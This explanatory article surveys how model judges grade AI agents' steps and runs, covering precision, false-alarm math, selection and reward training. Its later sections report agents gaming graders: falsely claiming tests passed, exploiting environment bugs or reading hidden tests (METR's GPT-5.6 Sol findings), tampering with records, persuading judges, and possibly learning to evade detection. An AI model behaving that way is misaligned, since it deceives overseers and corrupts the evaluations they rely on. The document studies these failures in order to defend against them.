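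Later steps can also make an earlier one look better or worse. Suppose the support agent can't verify the identity of the customer with the lamp and opens an old, unrelated order. A judge that stops reading there might call this a waste of time. Two steps later, the old order shows that the customer has a second account, and the identity check succeeds. A sensible search can likewise look like a waste of time once it finds nothing.

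A judge could therefore be assessing either whether the step was reasonable given what the agent knew or whether it helped. Only the first can be assessed while the agent is still working.

### Judges that cannot see the later steps

Pisupati and colleagues collected 185 customer-service runs from τ-bench and 40 data-science runs. Their judges graded each step using the conversation so far, the list of tools and the step itself. Three annotators, who could see the whole run, then reviewed the judges' flags. The percentages below come from the published counts.

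| Judge | Flags | Right step, right reason | Right step, poor reason | Should not have flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning | 430 | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning | 453 | 35% | 24% | 41% |
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 60% | 27% | 13% |
| All three | 1,131 | 49% | 26% | 25% |

In one of the wrong flags, the judge objected to a reasonable intermediate step in a coding run before the agent had finished. But lack of hindsight can't explain all of the wrong flags, because GPT-OSS-120B had the same evidence at both reasoning levels, and more reasoning cut its share of wrong flags from 41% to 16%. The prompt also told judges to report any error, including inefficiency, which probably made them stricter.

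The annotators did not search for errors that every judge had missed, so these figures measure precision, not recall. Qwen3 has slightly better precision than GPT-OSS-120B with high reasoning, but it found only 148 errors for the right reason, compared with GPT-OSS-120B's 250. Pisupati and colleagues also found no significant tendency for judges to flag agents from their own model family less often.

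### Scoring a turn on four dimensions

*ClawTrack* has 320 tasks in areas such as finance, law and retail. For each turn, a judge (Claude Opus 4.8) gives scores between 0 and 1 for goal alignment g, efficiency e, use of information i, and verification of results v. The turn's score is

s = g × (0.4e + 0.4i + 0.2v)

Suppose the agent refunds the correct $40 but hardly checks whether the payment went through. With g = 1, e = 0.8, i = 0.8 and v = 0.2, the turn scores 0.68. If the agent were instead pursuing something irrelevant, a g of 0.2 would reduce the score to 0.14, even if the agent worked just as efficiently.

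The rubrics depend on the stage of the run, so the judge doesn't penalize an early search for failing to verify results that don't exist yet. A run passes only if its outcome score is at least 0.75 and its average turn score is at least 0.60. One run had a perfect outcome score but failed because its average turn score was 0.38. The agent had spent turns 5 to 12 on irrelevant searches before finding the answer by chance.

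To validate the judge, Wu and colleagues had three experts score 50 turns from 25 tasks. The judge agreed with the experts' average scores with a Cohen's κ (kappa) of 0.851. κ measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement, and p_e is the share expected if each grader kept the same mix of grades but assigned them at random. Suppose two graders each call 90% of steps correct and agree on 90% of steps. By chance they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, so κ is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A κ of 0.851 is therefore a good result, though 50 turns is a small sample from more than 16,000 runs.

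The experts used the same rubrics as the judge and saw nothing after the turn they were scoring. Their agreement with the judge therefore shows that it can apply a rubric as they do, but not that the highly rated steps later proved useful. Across whole runs, process scores correlated with success at 0.466, so runs with better-rated steps tended to succeed more often, but the scores didn't reliably predict success.

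Wu and colleagues also graded the same runs with four judge models, whose scores had an average correlation of 0.81. Even with a high correlation, one judge could still be consistently stricter than the others. On the tasks without images, the best agent's average process score was only 0.67, so a slightly stricter judge could fail many runs that now pass.

### Progress over hundreds of steps

Wang and colleagues tested whether a judge can follow progress through long computer tasks. Their 305 tasks contain 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task, which the agent must complete in order. For every step, people recorded which subgoal it targeted, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. The labeling took 5 to 20 hours per task.

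Each judge received the entire run in one request, sometimes with hundreds of screenshots, so it had the hindsight that the judges in *Counsel* lacked. The table compares the best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning effort, with an independent human reviewer. Scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no", from 0 to 100.

| Question about the step | Judge | Human reviewer |
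|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal does it target? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Does the step make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Does the step complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |

The judge could identify when the agent had finished a subgoal but was much worse at identifying progress, even with the later steps available. Wang and colleagues suggest that some cases are ambiguous. If an agent adds a feature to a program and introduces a bug in the same edit, a judge could reasonably count that edit as progress or not.

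Feasibility can also be unclear, because a menu option may seem not to exist until the right submenu is open. People marked the subgoal infeasible in 15.3% of cases, while the judge did so in 5.1%. A judge that always answered "feasible" would score about 46 on that question, so the judge's score of 61.9 is modest.

Small errors on subgoals also add up. The judge's final verdict on whether the agent had completed a subgoal was right 94.1% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would get all nine verdicts right on 58% of typical tasks (0.941⁹). The human reviewer, who was right on 95.6% of subgoals, would do so on 67%. Errors probably cluster in difficult tasks, which would raise both the 58% and the 67%.

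This matters because *OSWorld-Pro* ranks agents by the share of tasks on which they complete every feasible subgoal. The top five agents scored between 74.8% and 77.7%, a gap of about nine tasks, and the judge's errors could easily change their order. The step labels are more useful for finding large problems. In one run, Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal but took 59 steps unrelated to the goal during one of them.

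### Separate scores for the whole run

A team can learn how an agent works without grading every step. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) gives each coding run separate scores for its end result, compliance with instructions, avoidable mistakes, pleasantness and use of tools. The judge must cite evidence from the run for each score. Coded checks supply a sixth score, for example by running tests or confirming that the agent changed only permitted files.

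The written reviews can show why a score is low. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 0.62 for its end results over 32 runs, and seven reviews criticized unreliable checking or reporting, such as claiming that tests had passed when the record showed failures.

The scores are more closely related when they are used to rank agents. Across 15 agents, the scores for avoidable mistakes and pleasantness correlated at 0.96, and those for end result and compliance at 0.89. The lowest correlation was 0.40, between the coded checks and the tool scores. Agents that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, which could explain the high correlations, but so could a judge's general impression of a run affecting several of its scores.

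Podivilov and colleagues have made only small, informal comparisons with human graders and leave a proper agreement study for later. Until that study is done, it seems safer to use the reviews to find problems than to treat the five judge scores as independent measurements.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of correct steps, and a team rejects any run with at least one flag. If the errors are independent, the chance of rejecting a clean run of n steps is

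1 − (1 − 0.01)ⁿ

For 100 steps this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. The table gives the result for other error rates and lengths.

| Correct steps wrongly flagged | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% |

If 5% of a service's 100-step runs are faulty and a judge wrongly flags 1% of correct steps, only about 8% of the runs it flags would be faulty, even if it caught every faulty run. To flag no more than 5% of clean runs, the judge could wrongly flag only about one correct step in 2,000.

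Real errors are rarely independent. A judge that applies the refund policy incorrectly may wrongly flag ten steps in one run and none in the next. In the extreme case, it flags every step in one of 100 equally long clean runs and no steps in the others, so it flags 1% of steps and only 1% of runs. A team therefore has to measure the false alarm rate on whole runs instead of calculating it from the rate per step.

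Averaging the step scores, as Wu and colleagues do, keeps one wrong flag from deciding the verdict, but it can also hide a serious mistake. If 19 turns score 0.8 and the turn that refunds $95 scores 0, the average is 0.76, above the pass mark of 0.60. *ClawTrack* needs its separate outcome score to catch a run like that.

### Turning step scores into a decision

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses the scores from any judge to decide, after each step, whether to flag a run as likely to fail. The method limits false alarms over the whole run. A false alarm means flagging, at any point, a run that would have succeeded.

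The method first needs a set of finished runs with their scores and a label for whether each run succeeded. Nobody has to label individual steps. A simple classifier learns from some of these runs to estimate g_t, the probability of success given all the scores up to step t. The method then calculates

M_t = ((1 − g_t) / g_t) × (π / (1 − π))

where π is the share of those runs that succeeded. M_t estimates how many times more likely these scores are in a failed run than in a successful one. If 80% of runs succeed, and the scores so far have lowered the estimate for this run to 50%, then M_t is 1 × 4 = 4.

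The method uses the remaining labelled runs to set the threshold. It records the highest M_t in each successful run and places the threshold near the top of these maxima. A run triggers an alarm exactly when its maximum crosses the threshold, so the calculation covers every step. It works for runs of different lengths and doesn't require the step scores to be independent.

The user chooses α, the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, and δ, the accepted risk that an unlucky sample makes the threshold too low. With 100 successful runs, an α of 10% and a δ of 5%, the threshold is the 96th smallest of the runs' maximums. Four of the 100 runs lie above it, and the gap between that 4% and the 10% limit allows for luck in the sample.

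The method can't flag anything until it has a sample of at least n successful runs, where n is the smallest whole number for which (1 − α)ⁿ is at most δ. At a δ of 5%, n is 29 for an α of 10% and 299 for an α of 1%.

Sadhuka and colleagues compared the method with simpler ones on six sets of mathematics and question-answering tasks. The table gives the results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, with α at a very lenient 40%.

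| Method | Successful runs flagged | Failed runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if the judge's score ever drops below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Judge's score, with a threshold from successful runs | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

The first method exceeds the limit. The second stays within it but misses most failures, so E-valuator catches more of them because of the ratio M_t.

Stopping flagged runs early also saves computation but reduces accuracy, because some of the stopped runs would have succeeded. On a set of mathematics problems, E-valuator used 84% of the original tokens, and accuracy fell from 57% to 49%.

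The guarantee assumes that the successful runs used to set the threshold are independent of each other and come from the same distribution as later successful runs. A new agent, a new judge or a different mix of tasks can break this assumption. The labels must also be right. If a shop labels runs by the final refund alone, a run that skipped the identity check counts as a success, and the method is designed to avoid flagging it.

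The limit on false alarms is also an average over successful runs. A shop could meet it overall while wrongly flagging far too many refunds and almost no address changes. Sadhuka and colleagues tested only mathematics and question answering, so they did not show how well the method detects failures when agents change databases or websites.

### Correcting a measured success rate

A team that only wants to know how often its agent succeeds can correct for the judge's errors afterwards. Call the share of successful runs that the judge passes its *success recall*, and the share of failed runs that it catches its *fail recall*. The judge passes some successful runs and some failed ones:

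observed rate = true rate × success recall + (1 − true rate) × (1 − fail recall)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + fail recall − 1) / (success recall + fail recall − 1)

The judge in the invented refund table passed 76% of runs, with a success recall of 90% and a fail recall of 80%. The formula gives (0.76 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.80, which is the true success rate in that table. The formula corrects the overall pass rate but doesn't identify which verdicts were wrong.

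The corrected success rate depends on the judge's recalls. In *OSReward*, a test of 27 judges on computer-using agents, one judge had a success recall of 92.7% and a fail recall of 87.7%. If it passes 50% of an agent's runs, the corrected success rate is about 47%. On the hard set, its recalls were 72.1% and 65.2%, so the same 50% pass rate gives a corrected success rate of about 41%.

Lower recalls also magnify sampling error. With 100 runs, an observed 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points. The correction increases this to about 12 points with the first pair of recalls and 26 with the second, before allowing for uncertainty in the recalls.

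Sometimes the formula gives an impossible answer. If the same judge passed 75% of runs, the first pair of recalls would give a true rate of 78%, and the hard-set pair would give 108%. A judge that passes only 72.1% of successful runs should not pass 75% of all runs, even if every run succeeded. Apart from sampling error, the only explanation is that the hard-set recalls don't apply to these runs. A wrong pair of recalls won't always produce an impossible rate, since 47% and 41% are both plausible.

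The formula still works when an agent improves, as long as both recalls stay the same, but they may shift when the tasks change. Mohammadi's reply-only judge wrongly flagged most clean full-price refunds but no clean escalations, so its success recall depended heavily on how many customers were due a refund. A shop that measured its judge on refunds would need a new sample of human-graded runs before correcting the success rate for address changes.

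## What happens when agents are selected or trained on the grade?

Correcting a measured success rate doesn't help a team that acts on individual verdicts. If the team keeps only the runs that the judge accepts, it keeps every run that the judge wrongly passed. If it trains the agent on the verdicts, the agent changes, and the judge's error rates from before training may no longer apply.

### Keeping the runs that the judge accepts

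Suppose an agent succeeds in 10% of its attempts. A judge accepts 91.1% of the successes and 11.1% of the failures, the rates that Sun and colleagues measured for Claude Opus 4.8, their most accurate judge. Out of 1,000 attempts:

| | Attempts | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 100 | 91 |
| Failures | 900 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 191 |

When an agent succeeds on 10% of its runs, only about 48% of the runs the judge accepts are real successes. This share is the judge's precision, and it depends on how often the agent succeeds. With the same judge, precision is 89% for an agent that succeeds half the time and 14% for one that succeeds 2% of the time. Selection therefore works worst on the hardest tasks, where a team has the most reason to use it. To reach 90% precision for the agent that succeeds 10% of the time, the judge could accept only about 1.1% of failed runs.

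The judge accepts 19.1% of attempts, so running the agent until the judge accepts one takes about five attempts on average. If the judge's errors are independent, the accepted attempt has only a 48% chance of being a success, however many attempts came before it. That is still much better than the 10% chance for a single unselected attempt.

Resampling can even lower the share of accepted runs that are successes when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose the 10% average comes from two equally common types of task, with the agent succeeding 20% of the time on one and never on the other. If the agent makes one attempt per task, 48% of the accepted runs are still successes. If it keeps trying until the judge accepts a run, the share is 67% on the easier tasks and zero on the impossible ones, for an average of 34%. On an impossible task, the judge accepts a failure after nine attempts on average.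 Limiting the number of attempts would correctly leave more of these tasks without an accepted run.

Selecting among agents has a similar problem, because agents fail in different ways. Suppose agent A succeeds 30% of the time and the judge accepts 5% of its failures, while agent B succeeds 25% of the time but writes such convincing reports that the judge accepts 20% of its failures. If the judge accepts 91.1% of both agents' successes, it reports a success rate of 31% for A and 38% for B, so a team that trusts these figures will choose the worse agent.

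### Why training can make the errors worse

Training repeats this kind of selection many times on versions of one agent. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the agent attempts the same task several times, and training makes the behavior in the better-graded attempts more likely.

When the agent that succeeds 10% of the time is trained on groups of eight attempts, all eight fail in 43% of groups. With a perfect pass/fail grader, the agent would learn nothing from these groups, since all eight attempts would get the same grade. The judge with the 11.1% error rate accepts at least one failure in 61% of these groups. So in about a quarter of all groups, training rewards only failures.

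Random errors of this kind mostly slow learning down. A success still has a 91.1% chance of a reward and a failure only 11.1%, so over many groups training favors success. The greater danger comes from errors that follow a pattern, because the agent's average reward is

ps + (1 − p)f

Here p is the agent's success rate, s is the share of successes that the judge accepts, and f is the share of failures that it accepts. The agent can increase its average reward by succeeding more often, which raises p, or by failing in ways that the judge accepts, which raises f. If a team only measures an agent, f stays fixed as long as the agent and its tasks do, but training can change it. An agent that always succeeded would earn 0.911 on average if the judge's error rates stayed the same, while one that always failed in a way the judge never caught would earn 1. If the agent tries a behavior that earns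 an undeserved reward, training makes that behavior more common, even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive.

*SeekJudge* measured this by judging every training run twice, once with the grader that supplied the reward and once with OSWorld's coded checks. The table covers 75 training steps for agents built on one small model, with results averaged over three kinds of computer task. CUAJudge and OS-Themis are other model judges. The coded checks also measured success on the new tasks.

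| Grader used as the reward | Rise in its own pass rate | Rise in the coded checks' pass rate | Its pass rate minus the checks', at the start | Same gap, at the end | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coded checks | 16.0 points | 16.0 points | 0 | 0 | 30.2% |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 points | 9.5 points | +8.2 | +12.4 | 31.6% |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 points | 5.1 points | −7.4 | +17.7 | 25.1% |
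| OS-Themis | 7.9 points | 5.0 points | −16.9 | −13.9 | 25.6% |

The agents' scores rose by 30 points under CUAJudge during training, but by only five under the coded checks. CUAJudge was stricter than the checks at the start and far more lenient by the end, although nobody had changed it. A team that had validated it before training would have wrongly expected it to keep erring on the strict side.

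OS-Themis shows that a judge can avoid this drift and still train agents poorly. The judge kept passing a much smaller share of runs than the checks did, so it probably withheld rewards from many successful runs.

SeekJudge's own result is more encouraging. Across two models and three kinds of task, agents trained on its scores succeeded on new tasks 3.3 percentage points more often than agents trained on the coded checks (standard error about 1.15 points). An imperfect judge can therefore be a better reward than a coded check. SeekJudge's use of partial credit may help explain this, but it doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because on presentation-editing tasks, agents trained on a pass/fail version of SeekJudge also did better than those trained on the checks (35.9% versus 30.4%).

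Both results warrant caution because the test sets were small, with at most 24 tasks for each kind of work. The SeekJudge reward also wasn't fully independent of the coded checks, since its makers had used about 1,000 of the checks' verdicts to tune how it combined its scores. And the checks can be wrong. On another set of runs, a different model judge and the coded checks disagreed 71 times, and a person who didn't know which verdict was which sided with the judge in 48 of those cases. Some of the 25 points that the checks didn't confirm under CUAJudge may therefore be real improvement.

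Cost also pushes teams toward weaker judges. Sun and colleagues estimate that one modest training run needs 51,200 verdicts, which would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $68 with their own small judge. If the agent kept succeeding in 10% of its attempts, Claude would reward about 4,700 successes and 5,100 failures, so 48% of the rewarded attempts would be successes. With the small judge, which accepts 86.6% of successes and 14.0% of failures, that share would fall to 41%.

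### An agent can change more than its report

A model that writes an answer controls only the answer's text. It can use that text to influence the grader, even by including instructions to the grader, but it can't change the answer key.

An agent may also be able to change the evidence used to grade it, because its job is to change the environment that supplies that evidence. If its permissions are too broad, it may be able to alter the record of the run or the check itself. In the lamp example, an agent that falsely claims a $40 refund is trying to persuade the grader. If it could edit the refunds table directly, it could record a refund that the customer never received, and even a flawless query would then return the wrong result.

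This also makes agents harder to measure. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR's main measure is the *50% time horizon*, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. Length here means how long the task would take a person, not how long the model runs (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

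METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using a strategy that the task forbids. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model that it had tested with the same agent software. The estimate depends heavily on what happens to those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
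|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the highest figure is nearly seven working weeks and the lowest is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. METR calls none of the three figures a robust measurement.

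Each way of scoring cheating runs has a different flaw. Counting them as failures may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved the task honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes measures how well the model gets a passing grade, which is of little use to someone who wants the work done. Even the 11.3-hour estimate depends on METR having caught the cheating, because any cheating run it missed still counts as a success.

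METR did not study where the behavior came from. Training on passing grades is a plausible source, but METR also notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says it did not change any conclusions as a result.)

Agents can also target the grader itself. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a July evaluation. Their report for METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the scorer worked.

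### Separating the grader from the agent

A team can run the grader on a separate machine and collect evidence from a source the agent can't edit. For the refund, the grader could check with the payment company whether the money moved instead of relying on the shop's table. The agent shouldn't be able to read the grader's files either, because in some of the cheating METR found, agents gained access to hidden tests or expected answers.

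Separating the grader from the agent protects the check and some of the evidence, but it can't stop the agent from persuading a judge. *SeekJudge* reports no tampering with CUAJudge, yet CUAJudge's pass rate still rose far faster than the coded checks' pass rate. Separation also won't fix a faulty test, which an agent can learn to pass without tampering with it.

### Keeping a second grader out of training

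A team can also score the runs with a *held-out grader*, whose verdicts are never used in the reward. If the pass rate rises under the training grader but not under the held-out grader, the agent may be learning the training grader's mistakes. The coded checks served as the held-out grader for CUAJudge.

The same idea can help with selection. Suppose the team keeps a run only if two judges accept it, each with the error rates from the first example. If their errors are independent, the share of real successes among accepted runs rises from 48% to 88%. But strong judges tend to fail on the same runs. If the second judge also accepts half of the failed runs that the first wrongly accepted, the share rises only to 62%. Asking the same judge twice would probably help even less, since its verdict rarely changes. A coded check or a direct query of the environment is therefore a better held-out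 grader than another model reading the same record.

A held-out grader also becomes less independent as the team uses it to choose between agents. If the team trains ten versions of the agent and ships the one this grader scores highest, it has selected partly for the grader's errors. The team then needs fresh evidence to estimate how good the chosen agent is.

### Rewarding the answer and the evidence together

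Another option is to make the reward depend on both the answer and the record of tool calls, so that a persuasive message isn't enough. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ParaAgent*, do this in part. They trained a small model to find tools in a large library, plan how to use them, and call them. The reward for a whole run is

0.1 × (share of reference tools found) + 0.4 × (share of reference tools called successfully) + 1.0 × (answer grade)

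The reference tools come from an earlier example of the task. The agent also earns a reward for planning its tool calls well and following the plan, but the training software multiplies that reward by the answer grade, limited to between 0 and 1. A good plan therefore earns nothing if the answer gets no credit. Without this multiplication, success on ToolBench, a set of tool-use tasks, fell from 49.7% to 40.6%. Yue and colleagues suggest that the agent could otherwise earn rewards for plans that were consistent but left out tools the task needed.

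The condition applies only to the planning reward. An agent that persuaded the answer judge without calling any tools would still get 1.0 of the possible 1.5, and an agent that called every reference tool but gave a worthless answer could get 0.5. A stricter rule would multiply the answer grade by the tool evidence, so an agent that claimed to have issued a refund without making a payment call would earn nothing. But this rule would also penalize an agent that found a valid way to do the task without the reference tools.

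The tool evidence is also fairly thin, because the software matches tools by name. A successful $95 refund would earn the same tool credit as a $40 one. Training can also make tool use a goal in itself. When Yue and colleagues added the rewards together before comparing attempts, instead of comparing each reward separately, the agent used more of the reference tools (46.5% versus 42.5%) but completed slightly fewer ToolBench tasks (47.0% versus 49.7%). They trained only one size of model, with simulated tools and model judges, so it isn't clear how well the approach would work with real tools.

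### Auditing rewarded runs

People can check a random sample of the runs that the judge accepted, since those are the runs that could have received an undeserved reward. If about half of the accepted runs are real successes, a sample of 100 estimates that share to within about 10 percentage points. They have to repeat the check during training because the share can change as the agent changes. They also need to check a sample of rejected runs to find successes that went unrewarded.

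Careful audits are slow. Sun and colleagues spent about 800 hours of human work to produce 1,019 graded runs, or about 47 minutes each. At that rate, grading all 51,200 runs from their modest training example would take about 40,000 hours, and grading 1% of them would take about 400. Their process used three people per run and further reviews, so a single reviewer would be faster but would make more mistakes. Reviewers can also be misled if the agent has altered the record they read.

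Audit results can also lose their value if the team trains on them. Penalizing the cheating that reviewers catch may teach the agent to stop cheating, or only to avoid the kinds they notice. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's visible misbehavior partly reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious problems. If later models showed much less misbehavior, METR might become more concerned, because the models could have learned to evade detection. METR therefore favors not training against a model's written reasoning, so that the model has less pressure to hide its intentions there.
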